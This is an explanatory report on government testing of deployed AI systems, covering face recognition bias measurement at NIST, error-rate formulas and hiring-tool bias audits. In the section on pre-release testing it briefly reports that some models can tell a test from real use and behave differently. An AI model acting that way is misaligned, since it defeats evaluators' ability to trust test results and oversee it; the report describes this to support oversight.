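# How governments can test AI systems already in use for bias, robustness and dual-use capabilities

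## What would it mean for a government to examine AI systems already in use?

Governments check many products after they are in use. Road safety agencies test cars already on sale and can order recalls, and medicines regulators collect reports of side effects for as long as a drug is prescribed. Artificial intelligence (AI) now has similarly serious uses. Police use it to search for suspects by face, employers to sort job applications, and hospitals to read scans, while people ask chatbots medical and legal questions. A government can examine whether these systems fail some groups more than others, whether they break down in settings their makers did not plan for, and whether they give dangerous help to people who intend harm.

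An AI system is deployed if it is in real use, even if only partly. A chatbot that a city council tries out on one page of its website counts. So does a model that anyone can download and run at home, although its maker may not know who runs the copies.

### The 2021 proposal

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark proposed that governments build a permanent capacity for this work. Whittlestone was then at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Clark was at Anthropic, which develops AI models of the kind such a scheme would examine.

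Companies develop and release AI faster than legislatures respond, so officials tend to meet a new application only after it has spread. Examples include face recognition from private firms such as Clearview AI, deepfakes (convincingly faked video), biased vision and language software, and recommendation feeds that radicalise viewers. But researchers had been working on the techniques behind these applications for well over a decade, and much of that research was public. AI researchers post their papers openly and score their systems on shared tests, so an outsider could follow how well software recognised objects in photographs, or how realistic its fake images had become.

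Governments did not monitor AI systematically. Instead, they convened experts, which Whittlestone and Clark thought was too slow and haphazard. They added in a footnote that officials can only call a meeting about something they have already noticed. They contrasted this approach with the regular collection of data on inflation, traffic and, during the COVID-19 pandemic, public health.

Later accounts describe a wider gap. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, says that in most cases governments do not know whether courts and utility companies are using AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points to information that stays inside companies: what data went into a model, what safety problems came up during development, and how the model did on internal tests. Public test scores cannot supply this information, and neither would Whittlestone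 and Clark's scheme, in which governments would examine only what an ordinary customer can get.

The proposal distinguishes measurement from monitoring. Measurement means gathering information that reduces uncertainty, so it need not be exact. If an official has no idea whether a benefits chatbot gives wrong answers one time in five or one time in five hundred, they can learn a good deal from a hundred test questions. Monitoring means repeating a measurement over time to detect changes. If the official asks the same hundred questions every month, they can see wrong answers jump from four to fifteen after an update, which a single round of questions could not reveal.

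Whittlestone and Clark regarded the best-known checks of their day, the academic Gender Shades project and the face recognition tests of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as periodic audits that governments should turn into a continuous stream of measurements. They also saw a use for comparing streams. For example, if tools for attacking computer systems improve faster than tools for defending them, a government can move money towards defence. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), uses "monitoring" more broadly, for any measurement after deployment, whether or not it is repeated.

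### Robustness, dual use and bias

Whittlestone and Clark describe three ways a deployed system can do harm: it can behave in unintended ways in a new environment, people can use it for harmful purposes its makers did not intend, or it can display harmful bias. Testers can look for the corresponding properties, which are robustness, dual-use capabilities and bias.

Robustness is how well a system keeps performing when its setting changes or someone attacks it. A car's lane-keeping camera lacks robustness if it follows the markings on a dry road but loses them under snow. Whittlestone and Clark warned that officials might find no established, usable measure of robustness, and suggested that governments pay for testbeds that compare a system's accuracy across environments.

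A dual-use capability is an ability that can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Whittlestone and Clark use the phrase without defining it. A coding assistant that spots a security hole in an online shop's checkout page helps the owner close it, but would also help a thief get in. Anthropic's Mythos model could detect severe vulnerabilities in all major web browsers and operating systems, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 post on the OECD's AI policy site. Anthropic gave several organisations access so that they could secure their software, but an attacker with the same access could have used the findings to break in. Testing for the ability alone therefore shows how much harm is possible, but not whether anyone is causing it.

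An AI system has a harmful bias if it works less well for some people, or treats them worse, because of an attribute such as sex, age or race. One example is a bank's automated phone line that understands most callers but keeps mishearing older ones. Whittlestone and Clark's wording covers bias that discriminates against a person's attributes "in such a way that the system doesn't perform as expected for them". That fits the phone line, where there is a right answer and the software gets it wrong. It fits less well when a system does exactly what its makers expected but still treats a group worse, as a hiring filter would if it copied a firm's old preferences.

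### One face search tool, three questions

A system can do well on one of these properties and badly on another, as Clearview AI's facial recognition software shows. A police officer uploads a photograph, and the software searches billions of stored images for matches and links to where they appear online. In 2021 the company entered its algorithm in one of NIST's tests. Biometric Update's *Clearview enters NIST biometric accuracy test with a splash amid image struggle* reported that its matching accuracy was consistently above 99 percent across all demographic groups. Even at that level, one group can suffer several times as many errors as another (0.8 percent against 0.1, for example), but this example assumes that the tool works about equally well for everyone.

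In 2024 a police officer in Evansville, Indiana, resigned after his department found that he had been running Clearview AI facial recognition searches for personal reasons. Smalley, in *Indiana cop who used Clearview AI facial recognition tech for personal reasons*, reports that the department discovered the searches when it audited officers' use of the tool during talks to renew its subscription. He had made far more searches than his casework could explain, and had entered a real case number to disguise searches for people unconnected to the case. Nothing in the account suggests that the software malfunctioned, and a less accurate tool would have been less useful to him. Blatt (2024), in *Advances in Facial Recognition Technology Have Outpaced Laws, Regulations*, a news release from the US National Academies, says more generally that concerns about misuse become more salient as the technology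 becomes more accurate.

Robustness is a separate property. According to the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), image quality affects accuracy, and images tend to be good when a willing subject faces a good camera at close range in good light. Security cameras generally produce worse images. A tool could therefore do very well on passport-style photographs and poorly on stills from a car park, for every group alike. Robustness and bias can also interact. Good lighting is especially important for capturing the right contrast on darker skin, so dim lighting may create a gap in accuracy between groups that tests on well-lit photographs would not reveal.

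A tester therefore needs different evidence for each question. Testing for bias requires photographs of many people, labelled by group. Testing for robustness requires photographs of the same people in good and bad conditions. In the case of misuse, an audit of the search records caught the Evansville officer, which no set of test photographs would have done.

### Why tests before release are not enough

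*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges an advantage of testing before release, which is that problems found earlier can be fixed more cheaply and completely. Bengio and colleagues add that repairs after deployment disrupt the services that depend on a system. Tests of deployed systems should therefore supplement tests before release, and the argument for them rests mainly on three facts about AI.

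Laboratory tests of AI systems can differ from the way the systems are used. The NIST test that Clearview entered measures whether a program can tell if two photographs show the same person. Police use Clearview to search for one face among a large collection, which gives it far more chances to pick out the wrong person. Clearview's chief executive said the company chose the two-photograph test partly because no other NIST test broke results down by race. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights (2024) objects more broadly that companies enter NIST's tests voluntarily and the results come from a laboratory, so NIST cannot say that the programs it evaluates represent all the face recognition in use across the country.

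The gap can be wider for chatbots because the outcome depends heavily on what people ask and what they do with the answer. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models adjusted to sound warm and empathetic. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored close to more reliable models on standard tests. In a medical study cited in the same review, models with strong test scores still produced unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions. Some models can also distinguish a test from real use and behave differently, so a good result is harder to trust. Weidinger and colleagues cite a December 2023 count in which fewer than 6 percent of generative AI evaluations took human interaction into account.

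Drug trials have long had the same limit. They come in stages, with strict rules, and still miss side effects that depend on who takes the drug and for what. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. A US database of incident reports helped reveal the link, and a warning and adjusted dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17 followed. The analogy works well for unexpected harms but less well for changes after approval, since a pill keeps the same formula and an AI system may not.

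Whittlestone and Clark stress that AI systems "are not static products", because developers update them with new data, often from users. A face recognition system may gain new photographs of people it already covers, or of groups that it used to cover badly. Either can raise or lower its error rates, so a test result describes only the version tested. When Clearview publicised its NIST scores, for example, its chief executive told Biometric Update that the company was still rolling out the algorithm that NIST had tested, so some police customers may have been using an older one.

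A generative model can also give different answers to the same question, because chance partly determines its words. A single good answer is therefore only a sample of what it might produce. A failure that occurs once in a thousand answers has roughly a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a hundred test questions, but a service that gives a million answers a day will produce it about a thousand times.

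More thorough testing before release would narrow some of these gaps, but companies have an incentive to develop and deploy systems quickly, which *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) says compounds the technical difficulties.

### Who should do the testing

Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to do much of this work themselves rather than buy it all from consultants. They argued that officials who run their own tests can tie them to decisions a ministry faces, and that the work trains public servants who understand the technology and can advise other departments. The tools also stay in public hands, so a dataset or search index made for one question can be reused for the next without a new contract. They also feared that without active government involvement, industry would take control of the standards and assess its own systems.

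Weidinger and colleagues draw a parallel with the early campaign against adulterated food in the United States, in which Harvey Wiley's team spent years testing the effects of various chemicals on a group of volunteers, the "Poison Squad". They doubt that anyone could have funded or coordinated such experiments without a central agency. Testing AI is also expensive. They report that one run of HELM, a Stanford test suite, on 30 models in 2022 required $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips for the open ones. A government monitoring AI systems in use would have to pay for such runs repeatedly.

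Whittlestone and Clark preferred a mixed model, in which government sets the objectives and keeps the core datasets and tools, while universities and companies do part of the work, especially where it needs deep technical expertise. This could range from extra money for teams already doing similar work inside existing agencies to a new department.

They also warned that a government might set up a "measurement body" that has no connection to the right parts of government and produces information that fits no particular decision. They recommended starting with small pilot projects that each meet a clear need of a specific part of government. One pilot would survey the datasets behind AI systems to see whom they leave out, then pay for new data to fill the gaps. Another would hold competitions to find weaknesses in widely deployed vision software. A third would keep a national record of concrete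 cases of harm. The advice is sensible, but it protects only the early projects, because a body that has grown beyond its pilots can still end up producing information that no one in government uses.

The paper ends with three predictions of what would follow "over the coming years" if governments did not adopt the proposal:

- Companies would exploit the lack of measurement to deploy AI whose costs fall on other people, and governments would have no tools to respond.
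- The gap in knowledge between government and industry would widen. Deployments would take policymakers by surprise, and hurried, imprecise and uninformed laws would follow.
- Someone else would fill the gap, most likely companies, by funding measurement schemes that serve narrow commercial interests.

These predictions are hard to check because they include no dates or quantities and assume that governments would do nothing. Governments did act. Britain and the United States founded AI safety institutes in 2023, and *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* counts 11 jurisdictions that have since set up similar bodies. But these bodies test general-purpose models, and the US centre's agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft are for tests before release. Whittlestone and Clark had asked for broader, ongoing monitoring of any AI already in use, including the face search tool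 in a local police station.

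## How do official tests measure whether face recognition fails some groups more than others?

Most of the official evidence comes from NIST, the US standards institute whose test Clearview AI entered in 2021. Companies and universities send NIST their face recognition algorithms. NIST runs them on government photographs that the developers never see, and publishes the results for each algorithm by name. Face recognition can make two kinds of error, which harm different people. News coverage tends to reduce the results to one accuracy figure, such as Clearview's 99 percent, which cannot show how often each error happens or to whom.

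### From two photographs to an error rate

A face recognition algorithm turns each photograph of a face into a list of numbers, then compares two lists to produce a similarity score. If the score reaches a set threshold, the algorithm reports that the photographs show the same person. The score is not a probability. According to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), developers choose their own scales, which may run from 0 to 1 or from 300 to 10,000, so a threshold that works for one algorithm may be useless for another, or even for the next version of the same one.

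A false positive is a reported match between photographs of two different people. A false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. When an algorithm compares only two photographs, NIST calls these errors a false match and a false non-match. Raising the threshold produces fewer false positives but more false negatives.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes a dispute over the choice of threshold. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran members of Congress through Amazon's Rekognition software, which matched 28 of them to mugshots of other people. A disproportionate number of the 28 were people of colour. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default threshold of 80 percent, when the documentation recommended 99 percent for police work. The ACLU replied that software this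 inaccurate at its default setting was dangerous. Both points are fair, and they show why an error rate means little unless the threshold is reported with it.

To measure the two errors, NIST assembles two sets of photograph pairs. Each pair in the first set shows the same person twice, and each pair in the second shows two different people. The algorithm scores all the pairs in random order, so the order doesn't reveal which set a pair came from. The false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that score at or above the threshold. If 30 out of a million such pairs do, the rate is 0.003 percent. The false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs that score below the threshold.

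The false positive rate depends heavily on which pairs of different people are compared. Almost any algorithm can tell an old man from a young woman, so random pairs make it look accurate. NIST therefore pairs people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. In an earlier experiment for the US Department of Homeland Security, pairing people by age, sex and race gave false positive rates about a hundred times higher than random pairing.

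NIST then sets a single threshold for each algorithm, usually one that gives an overall false match rate of 0.003 percent, and counts each group's errors at that threshold. This matches real use, since a passport gate normally can't change its settings for different people. Some academic studies instead adjust the threshold for each group until all groups have the same false positive rate and then compare only false negatives, which hides any difference in false positives that a single threshold would show.

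Measuring very low error rates takes many pairs of photos. As a rule of thumb, if a test of N pairs produces no errors, the true rate could still be as high as 3/N. For its comparisons of US mugshots, NIST used about 3 million different-person pairs for each of six groups, so it could detect rates down to roughly one in a million. Same-person pairs were scarcer, with 1,954,864 for Black men but only 10,995 for Asian women, which makes the false negative rate for Asian women much less certain.

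The group labels are rough. Mugshots come with a recorded race, but visa and border photographs come only with a country of birth. NIST uses country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity, and includes only countries with little recent immigration from other continents. Its "West African" results cover people born in countries such as Ghana or Nigeria, so they may not apply to a Black Londoner or a Black American, whose ancestry may be more mixed.

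To test the kind of database search that police use, NIST runs some searches for people who are in the database and others for people who are not. A false negative is a search that fails to return the right person. A false positive is a search for an absent person that returns anyone above the match threshold. To compare groups, NIST currently uses visa-style portraits to search a database of about 350,000 people photographed at border crossings.

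### Why better photographs mostly fix only one of the errors

False negatives happen when two photographs of one person look too different. The cause may be blur, shadow, a turned head or ten years of ageing. Some of these differences affect some groups more than others. One example is the effect of dim light on darker skin. *FRTE Demographics*, NIST's web page of running results, gives another, in which a camera that nobody adjusts for very tall or very short people photographs their faces at an angle. Better photography reduces both problems.

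NIST's large 2019 study shows that error rates depend heavily on the photographs. In US mugshots, Black people had the lowest false negative rates of any group. Police take mugshots to a standard that NIST developed for the FBI in the 1990s with both light and dark skin in mind. In border photographs, which officers take quickly and in worse conditions, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher false negative rates than others. Photo quality probably explains much of this reversal, but the mugshot result could also reflect how many years had passed between each person's two photographs.

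False positives happen when an algorithm rates two different people as too similar. A sharper picture does not help if the algorithm has never learned which features tell those people apart. The usual explanation is a lack of training photographs of people from the affected group. The Federation of American Scientists gives the extreme example of an algorithm trained on pictures of only one Black person, which would probably learn to associate dark skin with that individual. The 2019 results are consistent with this explanation, since many algorithms confused East Asian faces unusually often but several developed by Chinese companies did not.

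Still, NIST did not test for causes, and companies rarely disclose their training data. The Federation of American Scientists cites experiments in which error rates were unequal even with balanced training data. More varied data may well help but might not be enough.

Poor photographs can cause false positives as well as false negatives. In the talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026), the computer scientist who led the 2019 study, showed that a face only 32 pixels by 24 could get a high similarity score when compared with a stranger's. Good photographs remove most of the gap between groups in false negatives but leave much of the gap in false positives.

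### From Gender Shades to the 2019 study

Much of the public concern about bias in face software goes back to *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and labelled each by sex and skin type. They then ran them through commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that classifies faces as male or female. The products misclassified at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men, but up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women. Microsoft soon improved its results by balancing its training data, and a later audit checked all three companies again.

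But guessing a person's sex from one photograph is a different task from deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, complained that people widely cited *Gender Shades* and a follow-up study as evidence about face recognition, which neither had tested. They still took the studies as a warning that a person's demographic group can have a sizeable effect on software that processes faces, and that products differ a lot.

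Their own study directly tested 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were mugshots, visa photographs, portraits from applications for immigration benefits, and pictures of travellers entering the United States.

False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. In the high-quality immigration portraits, East Asians and people from West and East Africa had the highest false positive rates, and Eastern Europeans had the lowest. In the US mugshots, American Indians had the highest false positive rates. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men, and the rates were also higher for children and the elderly.

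The algorithms varied so much that Grother and colleagues refused to average across them, saying that would be like averaging the temperatures of Montreal and Miami. They advised system owners to "know their algorithm", because a customer normally uses only one and needs to know how that one performs.

### What the recent results show

The 2019 figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the software has become much more accurate. The Federation of American Scientists reports that in March 2026 the best algorithm for comparing two mugshots missed about one true match in 500, with its threshold set to allow one false positive in a million. NIST has continued to test for differences between groups. Its table for two-photograph comparisons, last updated in March 2025, covers 50 groups, which combine five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes.

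Large differences remain. The most accurate algorithm in that table had a false positive rate 358 times as high for West African women over 65 (about one in 50) as for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 (about one in 15,000). Its rate was about 17 times as high for West Africans overall as for Eastern Europeans overall. Across the ten best algorithms, that regional gap averaged about 23-fold, while the average gap was 4.6-fold between women and men and 2.9-fold between people over 65 and people aged 20 to 35.

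NIST also publishes charts for named algorithms. For Innovatrics 011, from a Slovak company, the false match rate was about one in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, one in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and one in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. The photographs were good frontal portraits, so poor photography does not explain the difference.

The Federation of American Scientists followed eight leading developers through NIST's results and found that some had narrowed their gaps over several versions. Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing (ROC) reduced their gaps by region, sex and age. Sensetime's gaps grew, and the other companies had mixed records. ROC's newest algorithm ranked fourth for accuracy on mugshots in March 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. That ranking counts only false negatives for all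 groups combined, so it doesn't show whether ROC's gaps are still narrowing.

In NIST's search tests, the gap between groups depends heavily on the algorithm. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that one in 500 searches for Eastern European women who are not in the database returns a false positive. At that setting, one algorithm on NIST's leaderboard produced about 200 times as many false positives for East Asian women, while another produced no more than three times as many for any group. Part of the 200-fold gap comes from the database, which holds 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women, so a search for an East Asian woman has over three times as many chances of a false match. Adjusting for this leaves a gap of roughly 60-fold.

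False negative rates also still vary between groups, especially by age. In results Grother reports, a Clearview AI algorithm from February 2024 searched 1.6 million airport photographs. When the stored photograph showed someone in their early teens and the new one was taken ten years later, it missed 15.5 percent of women and 22.3 percent of men. Some rival algorithms missed far fewer people.

The largest ratios may be inaccurate, because the narrowest groups have the fewest photographs and dividing one uncertain rate by another adds to the uncertainty. For Innovatrics 011, one NIST chart gives the rate for Polish men aged 20 to 35 as one in 16,000, while another gives one in 24,000 at the same threshold. Labelling errors can also inflate a rate. If a visa office files one person's photographs under two names, a correct match counts as a false positive, and such mistakes may be more common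 in some countries. The chief scientist of a leading face recognition company told the Federation of American Scientists that the gap between racial groups in practice is only about 1.5-fold. The company has a commercial interest in that figure and the report gives no data to support it, but it is a reason not to treat 358 as the typical gap.

### Turning many error rates into one number

A table with 50 error rates for each algorithm is hard to read, so NIST also publishes summary measures. The example table uses invented numbers to help explain three of them. It gives false matches per million pairs of photos of different people, for three algorithms and four groups.

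| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Worst ÷ best | Worst ÷ geometric mean | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A | 10 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 4 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Algorithm B | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 0.82 |
| Algorithm C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.33 |

The worst-to-best ratio divides the highest rate by the lowest. For algorithm A, that is 40 ÷ 10 = 4.

The worst-to-geometric-mean ratio divides the highest rate by the geometric mean, a kind of average. The geometric mean of four rates is the fourth root of their product. For algorithm A, the product is 10 × 20 × 20 × 40 = 160,000, whose fourth root is 20, so the ratio is 40 ÷ 20 = 2.

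The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, runs from 0 (all groups have the same rate) to 1 (one group has all the errors). It is the average difference in rates between pairs of groups, divided by twice the ordinary average rate. For algorithm A, the six differences average 15 and the four rates average 22.5, so the coefficient is 15 ÷ 45 = 0.33.

A very low false match rate affects some measures more than others. Suppose algorithm B's rate for group 1 falls from 1 false match per million to 0.1, and nothing else changes. Nobody is worse off, yet the worst-to-best ratio rises from 100 to 1,000. The ratio to the geometric mean rises from 10 to about 18, and the Gini coefficient rises only from 0.82 to 0.83. NIST considered this problem when it compared possible measures, according to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, and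 it came to favour the ratio to the geometric mean.

None of the three measures shows how many errors an algorithm makes. Algorithms A and C get identical scores, although A makes ten times as many false matches as C for every group. A buyer therefore needs to see the error rates as well as the summary columns.

### How small error rates grow in a search

A false match rate of one in a million may be negligible for unlocking a phone, but in a search that chance can recur with every face in the database.

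NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* sets out the standard calculation. If the false match rate is FMR, the chance that one comparison correctly finds no match is 1 − FMR. The chance that all N comparisons do so is (1 − FMR)^N. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore:

1 − (1 − FMR)^N

If a system searches for a person's photograph in a database of 100,000 other people from the same group, a false match rate of one in 100 million gives about a 0.1 percent chance of a false positive. A rate of one in a million gives about a 9.5 percent chance. If the first rate applied to one group and the second to another, 1,000 such searches in each group would produce about one false positive in the first and 95 in the second.

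The mix of people in the database also affects how often searches return false positives. In an example from NIST, a database holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is one in 100,000 between women and one in 10 million between men, and the algorithm never confuses a woman with a man. A search for a woman who is not in the database returns a false positive about 18 percent of the time, compared with 0.8 percent for a man who is not in it, even though women make up only a fifth of the database.

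The number of false alarms also depends on the number of searches. NIST imagines a casino that checks every visitor against a list of 500 known cheats, with a false match rate of one in a million. Only one visitor in 2,000 would set off a false alarm, but with 10,000 visitors a day, staff would have to deal with about five.

NIST warns that this formula does not fit every algorithm. Most search algorithms compare the photograph with each stored face in turn, but a significant minority do not. Some adjust each score based on the other faces in the database, and others use an index to avoid most of the comparisons. With some of these algorithms, the false positive rate stays about the same as the database grows, and the differences between groups also shrink. A government therefore cannot work out a search tool's bias from two-photograph results alone and has to test the searches themselves.

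### Do the best algorithms solve the problem?

Defenders of the technology argue that critics misread the 2019 study. In *The Critics Were Wrong*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, points out that NIST accepts algorithms from anyone, including small research groups with nothing on the market. The worst algorithms failed to match up to 99 percent of same-person pairs. ITIF argues that governments should judge the technology by the most accurate algorithms, and that the best of these had "undetectable" differences between groups in searches.

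In a NIST report, Grother and colleagues found no detectable difference in false positives between groups for search algorithms from several developers, including Idemia and NEC, whose NEC-3 was on many measures the most accurate they had tested. This is strong evidence that large gaps in face recognition are avoidable, so a government can reduce the problem by choosing its supplier carefully.

The finding covers less than ITIF's title suggests. NIST's 2019 search test used one database of 1.6 million US mugshots, so the "undetectable" result applies only to good photographs of Americans. Of the ten highly accurate search algorithms that ITIF examined, at least six had higher false positive rates for Black men than for white men at one threshold and lower rates at another, so whether they were biased against Black men depended on a setting that the customer controls. In its 2025 summary,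 NIST still reported that leading algorithms' errors are generally spread unevenly across groups, with exceptions.

A good result for NEC-3 also doesn't apply to a police force that uses a different algorithm. In 2019 most of the algorithms NIST tested had measurable gaps between groups, and agencies can keep using an old version for years after a better one appears. Grother lists the use of outdated algorithms as a separate risk.

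The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* makes a related defence of the weaker algorithms. The association says only four of 116 algorithms in the mugshot tests had a false match rate above 1 percent for any group, and one example had a rate of 0.025 percent for Black men. That rate is low for comparing two photographs, but under NIST's formula, a search of 10,000 Black men would return a false positive about 92 percent of the time. An operator would raise the threshold to prevent this, but that would cause more missed matches, and there could still be a gap between groups at the new threshold.

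Photo quality also makes it hard to apply test results to police use. ITIF estimated that if San Diego's police had used NEC-3 for their roughly 25,000 searches in 2018, and half the people were not in the database, they would have had 13 false positives. The estimate assumes that the police had photographs as good as NIST's. NIST's 2019 study used no images from video surveillance, and accuracy falls quickly as conditions worsen. The Federation of American Scientists reports that when the best mugshot algorithm matched pictures from a self-service kiosk to visa photographs, its miss rate rose from about one in 500 to one in 30. Kiosk pictures are still far better than typical security camera frames.

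Nobody has established whether poor photographs also widen the gaps between groups. NIST says poor photographs may increase or reduce the differences in false positives, depending on the algorithm. The Federation of American Scientists sees some evidence that gaps grow as the task gets harder, but a proper test would need a large collection of poor photographs with reliable names and group labels, and none exists.

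Many police searches do not use a threshold. The software returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps 50, and an officer looks through them. Every search for someone who is not in the database then produces false positives, whatever the person's group, so NIST's false positive rates no longer describe the risk that the officer will pick out an innocent person. Grother describes a variation with Clearview AI, in which a user who gets no results can lower the threshold until some appear.

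People can't be relied on to catch the software's mistakes, because they tend to struggle with the same faces. By March 2026, the United States had at least nine documented wrongful arrests, mostly of Black people, that followed mistaken face recognition matches. In one case, Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after software matched him to a grainy picture of a man in a hood. Police had also steered the witness towards identifying him, so the software was only partly to blame.

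NIST recommends that agencies already using face recognition test their working system, including by running large batches of searches offline, and set the threshold to suit the group with the most false positives. Britain's National Physical Laboratory has tested the search tool on the national police database in this way. A ranking on NIST's leaderboard cannot replace such a test, because the test uses the agency's own algorithm, database and settings.

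## How is bias tested in hiring tools, benefit systems and chatbots, and who decides what counts?

Face recognition can be tested against known correct answers, but hiring software usually can't, because an employer never learns how rejected applicants would have done in the job. Governments therefore mostly compare how often a system gives each group a good or bad outcome. Chatbots produce text rather than decisions, so testers ask them nearly identical questions and compare the answers. These methods can give conflicting results for the same system, and US officials now disagree about whether unequal outcomes count as bias.

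### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

A selection rate is the share of a group that a system picks. Suppose a tool that screens CVs passes 120 of 400 men and 55 of 250 women. The selection rates are 30 percent and 22 percent. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group, so the ratio for women is 22 ÷ 30 = 0.73.

The four-fifths rule treats any ratio below 0.8 as a warning, so this tool fails. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US agencies issued in 1978. Failing it does not prove that an employer broke the law. As the National Law Review explains, the guidelines tell employers how to show that a procedure with unequal results is job-related and necessary for the business. A call centre that needs fluent Portuguese speakers will reject more applicants from some backgrounds than others, but it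 can defend the language requirement as necessary for the work.

The ratio is unreliable for small groups. If five of ten men and three of ten women pass, the ratio is 0.6, but the rates would be equal if one more woman and one fewer man had passed. The ratio also depends on whether the tester counts passes or rejections. If 98 percent of men and 96 percent of women pass, the ratio of pass rates is 0.98, which is close to equal, but women are twice as likely to be rejected.

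### Why one system cannot satisfy every measure

An employer might argue that a fair tool should have equal error rates across groups, rather than equal selection rates. In general, no tool can achieve both if the share of applicants who would succeed differs between groups. The table shows an invented tool that accepts 80 percent of the applicants who would succeed and 20 percent of those who would not, in both groups.

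| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would do the job well | 500 | 300 |
| Good applicants selected | 400 | 240 |
| Poor applicants selected | 100 | 140 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 38% |
| Share of those selected who would do well | 80% | 63% |

The error rates are identical, but the impact ratio is 38 ÷ 50 = 0.76, which fails the four-fifths rule. To equalise the selection rates, the employer would have to take another 120 people from group B. Only 60 good applicants remain in that group, so at least 60 of the 120 would be poor applicants. The tool would then accept at least 200 of group B's 700 poor applicants, or 29 percent, compared with 20 percent in group A.

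The same thing happens with other numbers. Let p be the share of a group who would do well, t the share of good applicants the tool selects, and f the share of poor applicants it selects. The selection rate is then:

p × t + (1 − p) × f

If t and f are the same for both groups, the gap between their selection rates is (p for group A − p for group B) × (t − f). In this example, the gap is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, or 12 percentage points. It disappears only if the groups have the same p, or if t equals f, in which case the tool is no better than choosing at random.

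A third possible standard, shown in the last row of the table, is how often a selection turns out to be right. This also differs between the groups, even though their error rates are the same.

The choice between these standards depends partly on why the groups appear to differ. If group B really contains fewer people who can do the job today, equal error rates give every good applicant the same chance. But an employer usually judges who "would do well" from past managers' ratings. If those managers marked group B down unfairly, the error rates are wrong, and the gap in selection rates may be the better sign of bias. An official cannot tell from the test results alone which of these is true.

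### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 relies on the impact ratio. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent audit every year, post a summary online and notify candidates. The city Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires the auditor to calculate selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. According to JD Supra's *NYC Publishes Final Rule for AEDT Law and Identifies New Enforcement Date*, the audit must also cover combinations, such as Hispanic women, but may leave out any category that makes up less than 2 percent of the data.

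Many tools score people instead of passing or rejecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss disparities in the part of the ranking the employer uses. If 52 percent of men and 48 percent of women score above the median, the ratio of women's rate to men's is 0.92, even if everyone in the top 5 percent is a man and the employer interviews nobody else.

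*Null Compliance*, a 2024 study of the law, calls the audits "disparate impact audits" rather than "bias audits" because they measure only one kind of bias, and only for race and gender. An audit could find nothing wrong with a tool that rejects most people over 50. The law also covers only tools that carry a lot of weight in the hiring decision, so an employer that gives the software's score no more weight than an interview may fall outside it.

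The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined how well the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that city officials had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. It also reports that 75 percent of the staff's test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline never reached the responsible department.

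This is good evidence of weak enforcement, but it does not show how many of the tools were biased, because both reviews covered published audits rather than the software. City officials had not followed their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department has accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and plans to ask for demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

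### What British auditors found inside recruitment firms

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), audited companies that make or supply AI hiring tools and had volunteered to take part. For the ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), auditors read the companies' policies and design documents and interviewed their staff between August 2023 and May 2024. The auditors made 296 recommendations, and the companies accepted 97 percent in full and the rest in part.

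Most of the companies had looked for bias, and many used the four-fifths rule as their minimum standard. When they found a problem, they generally gave less weight to the information that caused it or stopped using that information. But several did not know the candidates' sex or ethnicity, so they used software to guess these, often from a name. The ICO concluded that such guesses are not accurate enough for monitoring bias.

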